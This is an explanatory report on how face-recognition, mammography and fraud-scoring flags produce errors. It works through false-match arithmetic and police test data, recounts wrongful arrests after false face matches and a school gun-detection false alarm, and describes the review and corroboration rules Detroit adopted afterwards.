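# Human review and corroboration of people flagged by AI in policing, medical screening and fraud review

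## What is an AI flag, and how often is it wrong?

Police forces, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick a few faces, scans or claims out of far more than their staff could examine. A flag is the output that singles out a person, scan or claim for attention. Usually, the software scores every item and flags those that score highest or pass a cut-off. Somebody then has to decide what to do. This can lead to an adverse action, meaning a step that harms or burdens the flagged person, such as an arrest, a stopped payment or an invasive test.

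In policing, a detective runs a still from a shop's security camera through a face search, which returns the custody photograph of a man who resembles the thief. In breast screening, software marks a patch on a mammogram as suspicious, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for a biopsy. In a benefits office, a scoring model rates a claim as risky, and a caseworker decides whether to hold the payment while she asks for documents. Almost everybody in a police photo database is innocent of the crime in question, most women screened do not have cancer, and most claims are honest. Because the targets are rare, a small error rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Face recognition is the clearest example because laboratories have measured its errors in detail.

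### How a face search works

A face search starts with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person, which may come from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media. The software locates the face, turns its features into a numerical template and compares it with the templates in a gallery, the database of known faces. British police search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of that system reports around 25,000 searches a month.

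Every comparison produces a similarity score, which measures how alike the two faces are. The score is not the probability that the pictures show the same person, and each algorithm has its own scale. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used cut-off scores from 0.7 to 0.9 in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), its test of the algorithm then in use on the Police National Database. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), its test of the planned replacement, the cut-offs were in the thousands.

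The search returns a list of candidates, the people who may be a match. Each candidate must score above a set threshold, and a separate setting limits how many are returned. The laboratory assumed a list of up to 200, ranked by score, but noted that lists in real investigations may be shorter.

A trained operator then looks through the list and decides whether any face matches the probe, according to the UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). If one does, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who makes further checks. Both are doing human review, which means that a person examines the flag, and can reject it, before anybody acts on it.

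Searches of this kind are retrospective, meaning the police use them after a crime to identify the person in a picture. Live facial recognition has the narrower purpose of finding people the police are already looking for. Cameras on a van or a lamppost compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and the system alerts nearby officers when someone resembles a person on the list. The officers then have to establish whether this is the wanted person. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that confirming identity may be all the police immediately need to do when a valid warrant exists, but when a search has newly suggested a name, they still have to connect that person with the offence.

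Errors also come to light differently after live alerts and retrospective searches. When officers stop someone after a live alert, that person can show identification on the spot. A retrospective search gives officers a candidate's photograph and name, and the offender may not be in the gallery. Retrospective searches have led to wrongful arrests in the United States.

### Why rare errors can fill a candidate list

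A false match is a reported match between images of two different people. Even a tiny false match rate per comparison can matter, because one search compares an image with every face in the gallery. *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out the arithmetic. It comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face-recognition algorithms. If the gallery holds *N* faces and the false match rate at the chosen threshold is *f*, a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one false candidate with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. This is close to *N* × *f* when *f* is much smaller than 1/*N*. The average number of false candidates per search is *N* × *f* whether or not *f* is that small.

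If a gallery holds one million faces and the false match rate is one in a million, a search returns one false candidate on average. About 63% of searches return at least one, and some return several. If the offender is in the gallery half the time and the search finds him in 90% of those cases, there are on average 0.45 right candidates per search, so about 31% of candidates (0.45 out of 1.45) are right. With ten million faces, the average number of false candidates rises to ten while the number of right ones stays at 0.45, and the share that are right drops to about 4%. The table varies these inputs, all of which are illustrative.

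| Faces in gallery | False match rate | Offender in gallery | Found if present | Right candidates per search | False candidates per search | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 90% | 0.45 | 1 | 31% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 50% | 90% | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 90% | 0.09 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 98% |
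| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 50% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.1 | 80% |

The calculation assumes that every pair of faces is equally likely to produce a false match, that each person appears in the gallery once, that the candidate list has no length limit, and that the threshold stays the same as the gallery grows. It also pools candidates from many searches, so 31% is an average. A candidate with a very high score is more likely than that to be right, and one just above the threshold is less likely. NIST notes that most search algorithms compare the probe with each gallery face in turn, but a significant minority do not, and some of these keep the false positive rate constant however large the gallery becomes. For those algorithms, the fall from 31% to 4% would not occur.

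As the lower rows show, a stricter threshold misses more offenders, but a much smaller share of its flags are wrong. Many police searches, however, use no threshold and simply return the most similar faces. NIST considers this appropriate for investigations after the event, where a person examines the results, and reserves thresholds for automated uses such as aircraft boarding.

In its test of the Police National Database algorithm, the National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches without a threshold for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 images. The right person came top in 3,510 of them. But if the person is not in the gallery, a search without a threshold still returns a list of names, all of them wrong. The operator cannot tell from the list alone whether the person is in the gallery.

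With a threshold, the National Physical Laboratory found the following trade-off, measuring false positives over 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery:

| Threshold | Right person returned, when present | Searches with a false candidate, when absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

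The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery. If false matches grew in proportion, the 2.7% at a threshold of 0.80 would become nearly three false candidates per search. This is a rough extrapolation, since the real gallery has a different mix of people and the algorithm may not scale that way. But it shows why a rate from a small gallery is a poor guide to the rate in a national one.

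British police have already faced this choice. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after learning in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for some groups. The share of searches that yielded a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The documents do not show how many of the lost candidates were correct. On the laboratory's good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only seven percentage points of true matches, so the steep fall suggests that many of the lost candidates were wrong, or that police images score far lower than the test images. Probably both are true. The Home Office and the council would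 not tell the reporters which threshold is in use.

### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Error rates for live systems can also be confusing, because errors can be divided by either scans or alerts. Western Australia trialled live facial recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 9 incorrect alerts. The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is the share of scans that led to an incorrect alert, but 3.1% of alerts were incorrect. The interim figures after three months showed a similar gap. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported 905,117 scans, 209 alerts and 8 errors, or 0.0009% of scans and 3.8% of alerts.

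Both rates are correct. The rate per scan is a passer-by's risk of a false alert on one walk past the van. An officer looking at an alert needs the rate per alert, because the million people who walked by without triggering an alert have no bearing on whether this person is the right match.

Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes the police commissioner, Col Blanch, as saying that nobody was arrested on an incorrect alert and that each incorrect alert ended in a conversation. It also reports an objection from Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who wants the force to wait for the courts and measure errors against the 122 arrests. He argues that if half of those arrested escape conviction, the error rate is 50%. That measure confuses acquittal with misidentification, since a court may acquit a man whom the camera identified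 correctly. But Rowlings is right that dividing errors by the number of scans makes the error rate look low, and the number of alerts is the natural replacement.

An error rate of 3% per alert is low, and not every deployment achieves it. London's Metropolitan Police had a lower rate in 2024–25, when POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counts 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts as true. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* reports that 2,554 of 2,632 alerts, or 97%, were wrong at the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff. Algorithms improved a great deal between those dates, but two other factors affect the error rate whatever the algorithm.

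One factor is the length of the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reported early in the trial that the state's list held only around 4,000 people. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimates one false alert per 57,000 passers-by with a list of 1,800 images, and one per 5,700 with a list of 18,000. Both figures are approximate because the laboratory scaled them down from a test with 180,000 images, in which only three of its volunteers set off a false alert. The other factor is how many wanted people walk past. If the 18,000-image list were in use and one passer-by in 5,700 were on it, false alerts would slightly outnumber true ones, because the Corsight system finds 89% of such people.

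The 89% also means that about one wanted person in nine goes unnoticed. Neither the rate per scan nor the rate per alert includes those misses.

### Poor images and demographic groups

Misses and false matches have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page from its continuing Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, attributes misses largely to image quality. For example, a camera that under-exposes dark skin, or one at the wrong angle for a very tall person, makes it harder to link two pictures of the same face. False matches happen mainly because two people look alike, and they occur even in pristine photographs. They are more common in one group than another when an algorithm systematically gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from that group, which can happen if the training images included few people from it. Better cameras will therefore reduce misses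 but won't remove the differences between groups in false matches.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) report an experiment that fits this account. They generated synthetic faces, degraded them step by step in contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution, and searched for each in a gallery of 167 faces with an open-source algorithm. Misses rose as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly peaked near the original quality and fell as the images degraded, although low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many of them. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people, and highest for Black women. The gallery is too small to estimate the error rates of a police search, but the pattern is still relevant to police use. If a blurred probe image shows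 a man who is in the gallery, his own photograph may score too low to appear, and a search with no threshold will still fill the list with other people.

The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test found the largest measured differences between groups in British police use. At a threshold of 0.80, when the person was absent from the gallery, the system returned a false candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The test had only 401 volunteers, 60 of them Black women, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance. At a threshold of 0.90, no group had any false positives, but the groups differed in their rates of missed matches. The search returned the right person for 98% of Asian, 91% of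 white and 87% of Black subjects.

A false match in a retrospective search harms someone in the gallery who resembles the person in the probe image. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity, so who gets wrongly flagged depends on who is being searched for as well as on how the algorithm performs. At a threshold of 0.70, with probe images divided evenly between groups, white men made up 4% of top-ranked false candidates and Black women 37%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the probes to match police arrest numbers, the share for white men rose to 29% and the share for Black women fell to 9%.

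Newer algorithms do much better on good photographs. By July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found when set to return a false candidate in one search per thousand, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, claims first place in every mugshot category of NIST's August 2026 results, including a gallery of 12 million people, but a ranking doesn't show how often an algorithm is wrong.

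The independent evidence on an Idemia algorithm comes from the National Physical Laboratory, which tested the one the Home Office bought for its new national service. The algorithm made no errors for any demographic group across a range of thresholds. Outside that range, error rates differed between groups. At a looser threshold that gave 5% false positives overall, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. The probe images were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, which few security cameras produce. Finding no false positives in a few thousand searches of a 180,000-image database is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to roughly one in a thousand, which could rise to several per hundred in a database a hundred times the size.

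### Leads and evidence

Even a correct match establishes only that two pictures show the same person. The man in the shop's footage may be a customer who left before the theft. Police guidance therefore treats a match as a lead, which justifies further enquiry but does not by itself justify action against a person. The Home Office describes results from the Police National Database as "not evidential" and requires officers to look for corroboration before making operational decisions. The Western Australia Police Force tells the public that a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest.

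These policies require both human review and corroboration. In human review, a reviewer checks whether the probe is clear enough to search and whether the candidate really resembles the person in it. Corroboration is evidence for the same conclusion that does not derive from the flag, such as a fingerprint at the scene or a phone record that places the candidate there. Review cannot replace corroboration, because the software picked the candidate out of millions for his resemblance to the person in the probe, and a reviewer will usually see a likeness even if he is the wrong man. How often reviewers reject the wrong candidate has to be measured by experiment.

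The distinction between review and corroboration also applies outside policing. A caseworker who reads through a flagged benefit claim is reviewing it, and an employer's payroll record that contradicts the claim corroborates the suspicion. A radiologist who looks again at the marked patch on a mammogram is reviewing it, and a biopsy supplies independent evidence. But a biopsy is invasive, so corroboration in medicine sometimes requires an adverse action, which the patient has to undergo based only on the flag and the review.

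## How have false face matches led to arrests?

In the wrongful arrests that have become public, police seldom acted on a face match alone. An officer had usually compared the photographs and agreed with the software, and in about half the cases a witness had picked the same person from a set of pictures. Police treated these steps as confirmation, although both relied on the same resemblance that had produced the match. Few investigators checked where the person had been at the time of the crime.

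### Lineups after the search

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first publicly reported arrest to follow a false face match. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the case began with the theft of several watches from a Shinola shop in 2018. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police for a face search. Nobody rejected the image as too poor to search, and the search returned the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match.

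Detectives put that photograph in a photo lineup, which shows a witness the suspect's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent, called fillers. The witness was a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had seen the thief only in the same footage, so the contractor could only repeat the comparison that the software had already made. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant, leaving out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the software's match and the lineup were. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to new rules.

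Detroit police also arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking in February 2023 and held her for 11 hours. In this case, an actual eyewitness, the victim, had picked her from a lineup, but the lineup contained the photograph that the facial recognition search had returned. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the lead detective knew no witness had described the carjacker as pregnant, but did not go back to ask them. Detroit's police chief, James White, said the software had worked as designed and blamed the detective. He said that using the matched photograph broke department policy and was like putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup".

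The police had a better argument for arresting Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Investigators ran a still from the car park's cameras through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson as an 85% match. He lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer picked Richardson from a lineup, and the buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, later did the same. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that the match and the two identifications established probable cause, the reasonable grounds that US law requires for an arrest (*Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*).

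Richardson learned about the warrant when he called the police to his home over an unrelated disturbance. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina during the sale.

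The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor. Both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller, and a judge had found probable cause. Two such witnesses would normally be strong evidence, far better than the contractor in the Detroit case. But both chose from lineups that included a man the software had picked because he resembled the seller, so their agreement with the software is weaker evidence than it seems.

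The match score may have made police more confident. Richardson's wife said an officer gave the 85% match as the reason for the charge, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. The sheriff's office calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", which makes it easy to mistake for the chance that Richardson was the seller. The same office had earlier returned a 93% match for Robert Dillon, who was also innocent, when Jacksonville Beach police were investigating an attempt to lure a child. Biometric Update reported that two witnesses also picked Dillon from a lineup.

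### Officers who repeated the comparison

No witness backed up the face match in the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom Maryland police accused of bank fraud. In December 2019 and January 2020, somebody impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. According to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, an investigator at SunTrust bank shared the security pictures on CrimeDex, an online network where police and company investigators exchange tips. Somebody on the network replied with Williams's name, but it is still unclear who.

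In March 2020 the bank's investigator told Montgomery County police that the respondent had "suggested, using facial recognition software" that Williams was the suspect. About a week later he wrote to police in the other two counties that the woman "was recognized" as Williams, from the Montgomery case. Detectives there could not tell from his emails that the name had started as a stranger's suggestion based on software.

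Each force compared photographs of Williams with the bank's stills, thought they showed the same woman and charged her. Two of the forces also cited her past convictions for cheque fraud. The convictions made her a more likely suspect than a random member of the public, but the search had compared the stills with arrest photographs, so almost anyone it returned would have had a record of some kind. Yu and Wessler, writing for the ACLU, point out that the detectives ignored a lead from one fraudulent cheque, which was payable to a name with no link to the accounts.

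Guards at an army base in Oklahoma detained Williams on 23 June 2021, when an identity check turned up the Maryland warrants. She was helping one of her daughters deliver food. She told the officer who questioned her in Maryland that she had never been to the state before her arrest, and offered to take a polygraph test. He answered that it was "very obvious it's you". She spent six months in jail.

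Angela Lipps's case also involved bank fraud, a distant suspect and a lead from another organisation, but in her case the police ran a face search on the wrong picture. In April and May 2025, a woman with fake identity cards withdrew money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph on one of the cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service, which returned a social media picture of Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee. The West Fargo police passed her name to detectives in Fargo.

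In March 2026, Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said his detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures from the banks, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He acknowledged that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it. Even a correct match might therefore not have led police to the woman at the bank counter. The officer in charge appears to have relied on a comparison with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*.

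US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, while she was looking after a neighbour's children, and she stayed in custody until 24 December. The false match may not account for all 163 days. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations.

Lipps alleges in her lawsuit that a West Fargo investigator looked at the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. If that is true, the neighbouring force obtained its nationwide warrant using a match that West Fargo police considered too weak to act on.

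Fargo's explanation changed over time. Zibolski first said that prosecutors had found enough probable cause to file charges and that "the system isn't perfect". Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors* reports that he later admitted "missteps", which he attributed to a lack of knowledge or an oversight, and restricted the use of face recognition. But he kept the investigation open, saying that the police were not yet certain whether Lipps was involved. After she sued, the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, denied breaking the law. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they say investigators used other methods alongside face recognition, but concede that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no training in it.

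A similar case in England became public in early 2026. Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes, and a search of the Police National Database returned Alvi Choudhury, who lived about 100 miles away in Southampton. They asked Hampshire Police to arrest him. Choudhury had no convictions. His picture was in the database because of an earlier wrongful arrest, and it was more than four years old at the time of the burglary. He spent almost ten hours in custody. When officers came to interview him, they quickly agreed that he was not the man in the footage.

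This account of Alvi Choudhury's arrest comes from *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould, who is suing on his behalf, so it gives only one side. Gould believes that the officers who first reviewed the match saw two men of Asian appearance and missed the clear differences between them. One police force had chosen Choudhury from a photograph, and Hampshire officers arrested him at that force's request. They might have noticed the mistake at his door if they had brought the still with them.

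### Records that nobody checked

Evidence in favour of these six people was usually easy to find.

| Person | Time held | What cleared the person, or could have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Williams | 30 hours | A careful look at the footage, according to the ACLU, which names no alibi record |
| Porcha Woodruff | 11 hours | A question to the witnesses about whether the carjacker was pregnant |
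| Kimberlee Williams | 6 months | Social media posts geotagged to Oklahoma |
| Angela Lipps | 163 days | Bank records showing purchases in Tennessee |
| Jalil Richardson | 86 days | Timesheets from his job in North Carolina |
| Alvi Choudhury | Almost 10 hours | A look at him next to the picture of the burglar |

Defence lawyers produced Lipps's bank records and Richardson's timesheets only after their clients had spent weeks or months in jail. The police could have asked Richardson's employer for the timesheets before seeking a warrant. Bank records may be harder for police to get, but fraud investigators deal with banks anyway.

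When a suspect lives far from the scene of a crime, an officer should ask how the suspect came to be there, even though distance does not prove innocence, since people do travel to commit fraud. According to Yu and Wessler, police appear not to have looked into that question for Kimberlee Williams, Lipps or Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a Louisiana warrant in 2022.

In other cases on the ACLU's list, police already had evidence against the match or were due to receive it. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in April 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had full sleeves of tattoos that the suspect lacked. Police investigating Nijeer Parks in New Jersey did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

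### What judges did not know

A judge or magistrate who reviews a warrant application is supposed to catch weak cases. The police in Anne Arundel County, one of the three forces that charged Kimberlee Williams, told the Washington Post that they corroborate outside tips before applying for charges, and that an independent judicial officer then reviews every charge for probable cause. The other two forces did not respond. A judicial officer can assess only what the police put in the application. Anne Arundel's detectives had not learned from the bank that the name came from face recognition. Montgomery County's detective knew this but left it out when he applied for charges. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer at the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, told the Post that such omissions bury the unreliable step in the investigation.

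Police can also leave out evidence that casts doubt on a match. In Dillon's case, they searched licence plate readers and found no trace of his car near the restaurant where the suspect had been seen. The suspect was also a "regular" there, while Dillon lived five hours away. According to the ACLU of Florida, which represents him, the police left all of this out of the warrant application. In Fargo, Lipps alleges that Heck presented the match to the judge as a positive identification, which Heck denies.

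Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling is early, and a court has yet to decide whether the detective had any other evidence. Osorio says that Florence's own policy already treated face matches as leads only.

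### A correct review that did not reach the police

In the face-recognition cases, people trusted a doubtful match more as it passed from one person to the next. At a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers correctly rejected a flag, but police came anyway. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches security camera images for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of crisps while he waited with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

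Omnilert's staff saw the image first. A spokesperson told CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company had verified and forwarded it within seconds. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. Under the district's procedure, the response should have ended there. But at 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officers arrived at 7:23. Several had their guns drawn, and they made four students kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

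Like other administrators, the principal had received the alert by text message, for information only. She opened the video on her phone and zoomed in. Maryland's inspector general for education found that zooming in could cause a user to miss the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reported. The principal told investigators she noticed the message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

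The students' lawyers say instead that she overrode the cancellation. The inspector general's explanation is more plausible because the cancellation was easy to miss on a phone. Either way, nothing prevented her from passing on an alert that the reviewers had already rejected.

Her doubts did not reach the officers either. She had written that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The students allege that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

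The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said that the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to check. Omnilert apologised to the students after they sued in November 2026, and told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts had required police, according to the inspector general, so an unconfirmed alert is a very weak reason to send armed officers.

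### How many wrongful arrests are known?

When Yu and Wessler published Kimberlee Williams's story in April 2026, they counted 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after false face matches. By June the ACLU had added Richardson and counted at least 15. In September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number of known cases at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays Fox News. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the number at at least nine as of March 2026.

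The counts of nine in March and 14 in April probably differ because the two organisations knew of different cases or had different criteria for including them. New arrests cannot explain the gap, because police had made every arrest on the ACLU's April list by August 2025. Some cases are open to dispute. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office does not accept that face recognition caused Richardson's arrest, and a researcher who counted only arrests without witnesses would leave him out.

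Every count of these arrests is also out of date. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, and Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024, was not on the ACLU's list in April 2026.

Police failure to disclose face searches explains much of this delay and probably hides other cases. Kimberlee Williams did not learn for years that a face search had led the police to her. The Washington Post found that police often use the software without telling the accused or their lawyers, and Wessler told Fox News that some officers deliberately avoid recording its use. Defendants who do not know about a search cannot challenge it, and if they plead guilty or the charges quietly lapse, nobody will count their cases as false matches.

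The known cases probably also over-represent people with unusually good alibis. Richardson was at work nearly 400 miles away, and Lipps was about 1,200 miles from Fargo. Someone who lives a few streets from the crime and was home alone at the time would find it much harder to show that the match was wrong.

For these reasons, the counts are minimums, and nobody can use them to calculate an error rate per search. That would require the true number of wrongful arrests and the number of searches, and there is no national total of searches by US police. In Britain, the Home Office has given a figure for searches of the national database, but nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed. Even with both numbers, a rate per search would look reassuringly low, as the rate per scan does for live cameras. It would be more useful to know what share of arrests following a face match were of the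 wrong person. To calculate that, police would have to record which arrests began with a search.

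## What rules did police and legislators adopt afterwards?

Many of the police forces that made these wrongful arrests already had a rule against relying on a face match. In a letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland points out that officers in most of the known US cases had received a written warning that the result was only a lead. The warning in Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey included the words "NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST", and police arrested him anyway. Officers knew they had to investigate further but didn't know what evidence would be enough, so many went straight to a lineup.

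The rules now in force or under discussion fall into three levels of strictness. A "lead only" rule leaves the choice of further evidence to the officer. A "not the sole basis" rule bars police from arresting on the match alone but lets them count it alongside other evidence. The strictest rules require independent evidence before police show a witness a lineup, and again before they arrest anyone.

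### Detroit before the settlement

Detroit's first rule allowed police to use a face recognition match only as a lead. The ACLU of Maryland quotes this rule from a directive dated 19 September 2019, four months before police arrested Robert Williams. But the police department told Michigan Public, in *It didn't make sense at all*, that general policies applied when officers arrested Williams and that it wrote a policy specific to face recognition afterwards. The search may have come before the directive, which would explain part of the discrepancy.

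According to the department, the new policy required three independent sign-offs before investigators could use a match. In the current version, these come from two examiners and a supervisor in the Crime Intelligence Unit, which runs the searches. This review guards against one examiner's careless comparison, but all three people look at the same pair of faces, so their agreement does not corroborate the match. The sign-offs also did not prevent Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023.

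After Woodruff sued, the department made further changes in August 2023. Two captains had to review any warrant request that followed a face search, Biometric Update reports. Lineups had to be sequential and double-blind, which means the witness sees the photographs one at a time and the officer showing them does not know which one is the suspect. Officers working on the case could no longer run the lineup.

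A captain might have noticed that no witness had described the carjacker as pregnant. An administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect cannot steer a witness towards them, even by accident. But neither change stops a witness from picking a lookalike who is in the lineup because the software flagged them.

### The 2024 settlement

The settlement of Williams's lawsuit took effect on 28 June 2024, and the ACLU of Maryland attached its full text to the letter. The city committed to two revised directives, one on face recognition and one on lineups, which together cover an investigation from the search to the arrest.

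A detective may request a search only for a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, which is roughly a break-in by someone armed or while somebody else is at home. The crime in Williams's case, the theft of watches from a shop, is not on the list. Nobody rejected the blurry still in that case, but an examiner must now describe the quality of the probe image and reject the request if the image is unsuitable.

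If the examiners and their supervisor agree on a candidate, they write a lead report. It must show the probe image before and after any enhancement and list whatever makes the image less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. It must also state when the candidate's photograph was taken and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. A match is more doubtful if the search returned only an old photograph when the database also holds newer ones.

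However, the form has no box for the candidate's rank, which a magistrate would want to know if it were low. An expert witness in Williams's lawsuit testified that he was only the ninth-best match, according to Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*.

Police may show a lineup only to someone who saw the offender in person. This rules out a witness like the security contractor in Williams's case, who had seen only the footage. Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm "an independent basis supported by reliable evidence" for believing that the suspect committed the crime, and a face match alone does not count. The lineup may not include an image derived from face recognition, and officers may not tell the witness that they used the software.

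The ban on the matched image gives less protection than it appears to, because a different photograph of the same man would show much the same resemblance. The requirement for independent evidence gives more, because it should keep a man out of the lineup altogether if his face is the only thing connecting him to the crime.

Officers must establish probable cause for an arrest by methods other than face recognition. A match plus a lineup identification is not enough, and the directive requires "additional independent reliable evidence". Its examples include phone data, DNA, a timeline and eyewitness testimony, though whether testimony is independent can be disputed. Testimony from a neighbour who recognised the robber before anyone ran a search would clearly be independent, but a description of the robber's face from a witness who had already chosen him from a lineup would not. The investigator's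 commanding officer and the commander of Investigative Operations must both approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

Officers must attach the lead report to any warrant request that names the candidate. In Williams's case, the detective had left the weaknesses of the match out of his application. Prosecutors must also receive the report if they file charges. Michigan Public reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when face recognition was used as evidence.

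Jacksonville's evidence against Jalil Richardson, a match and two lineup identifications, would not have been enough under these rules. In Detroit, a supervisor would have needed another reason to suspect Richardson, who was in North Carolina, before either witness saw his picture. The sale of a stolen car would also not have justified a search there.

The settlement also requires training for detectives, including on why a match's accuracy depends on the probe image and on the lower accuracy for people with darker skin. The department had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants up to 10 August 2023, using a log of search requests that began in February 2017. It had to notify the prosecutor wherever a match, or a match plus a lineup, was the only support for an arrest.

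The federal court can enforce all of these terms for four years, until June 2028. During that time the city may add to the new protections but may not weaken them. After that, it could loosen the rules with the approval of its Board of Police Commissioners. Williams had wanted the department to stop using face recognition altogether, but the settlement does not require that.

### Fargo's rules after the Lipps case

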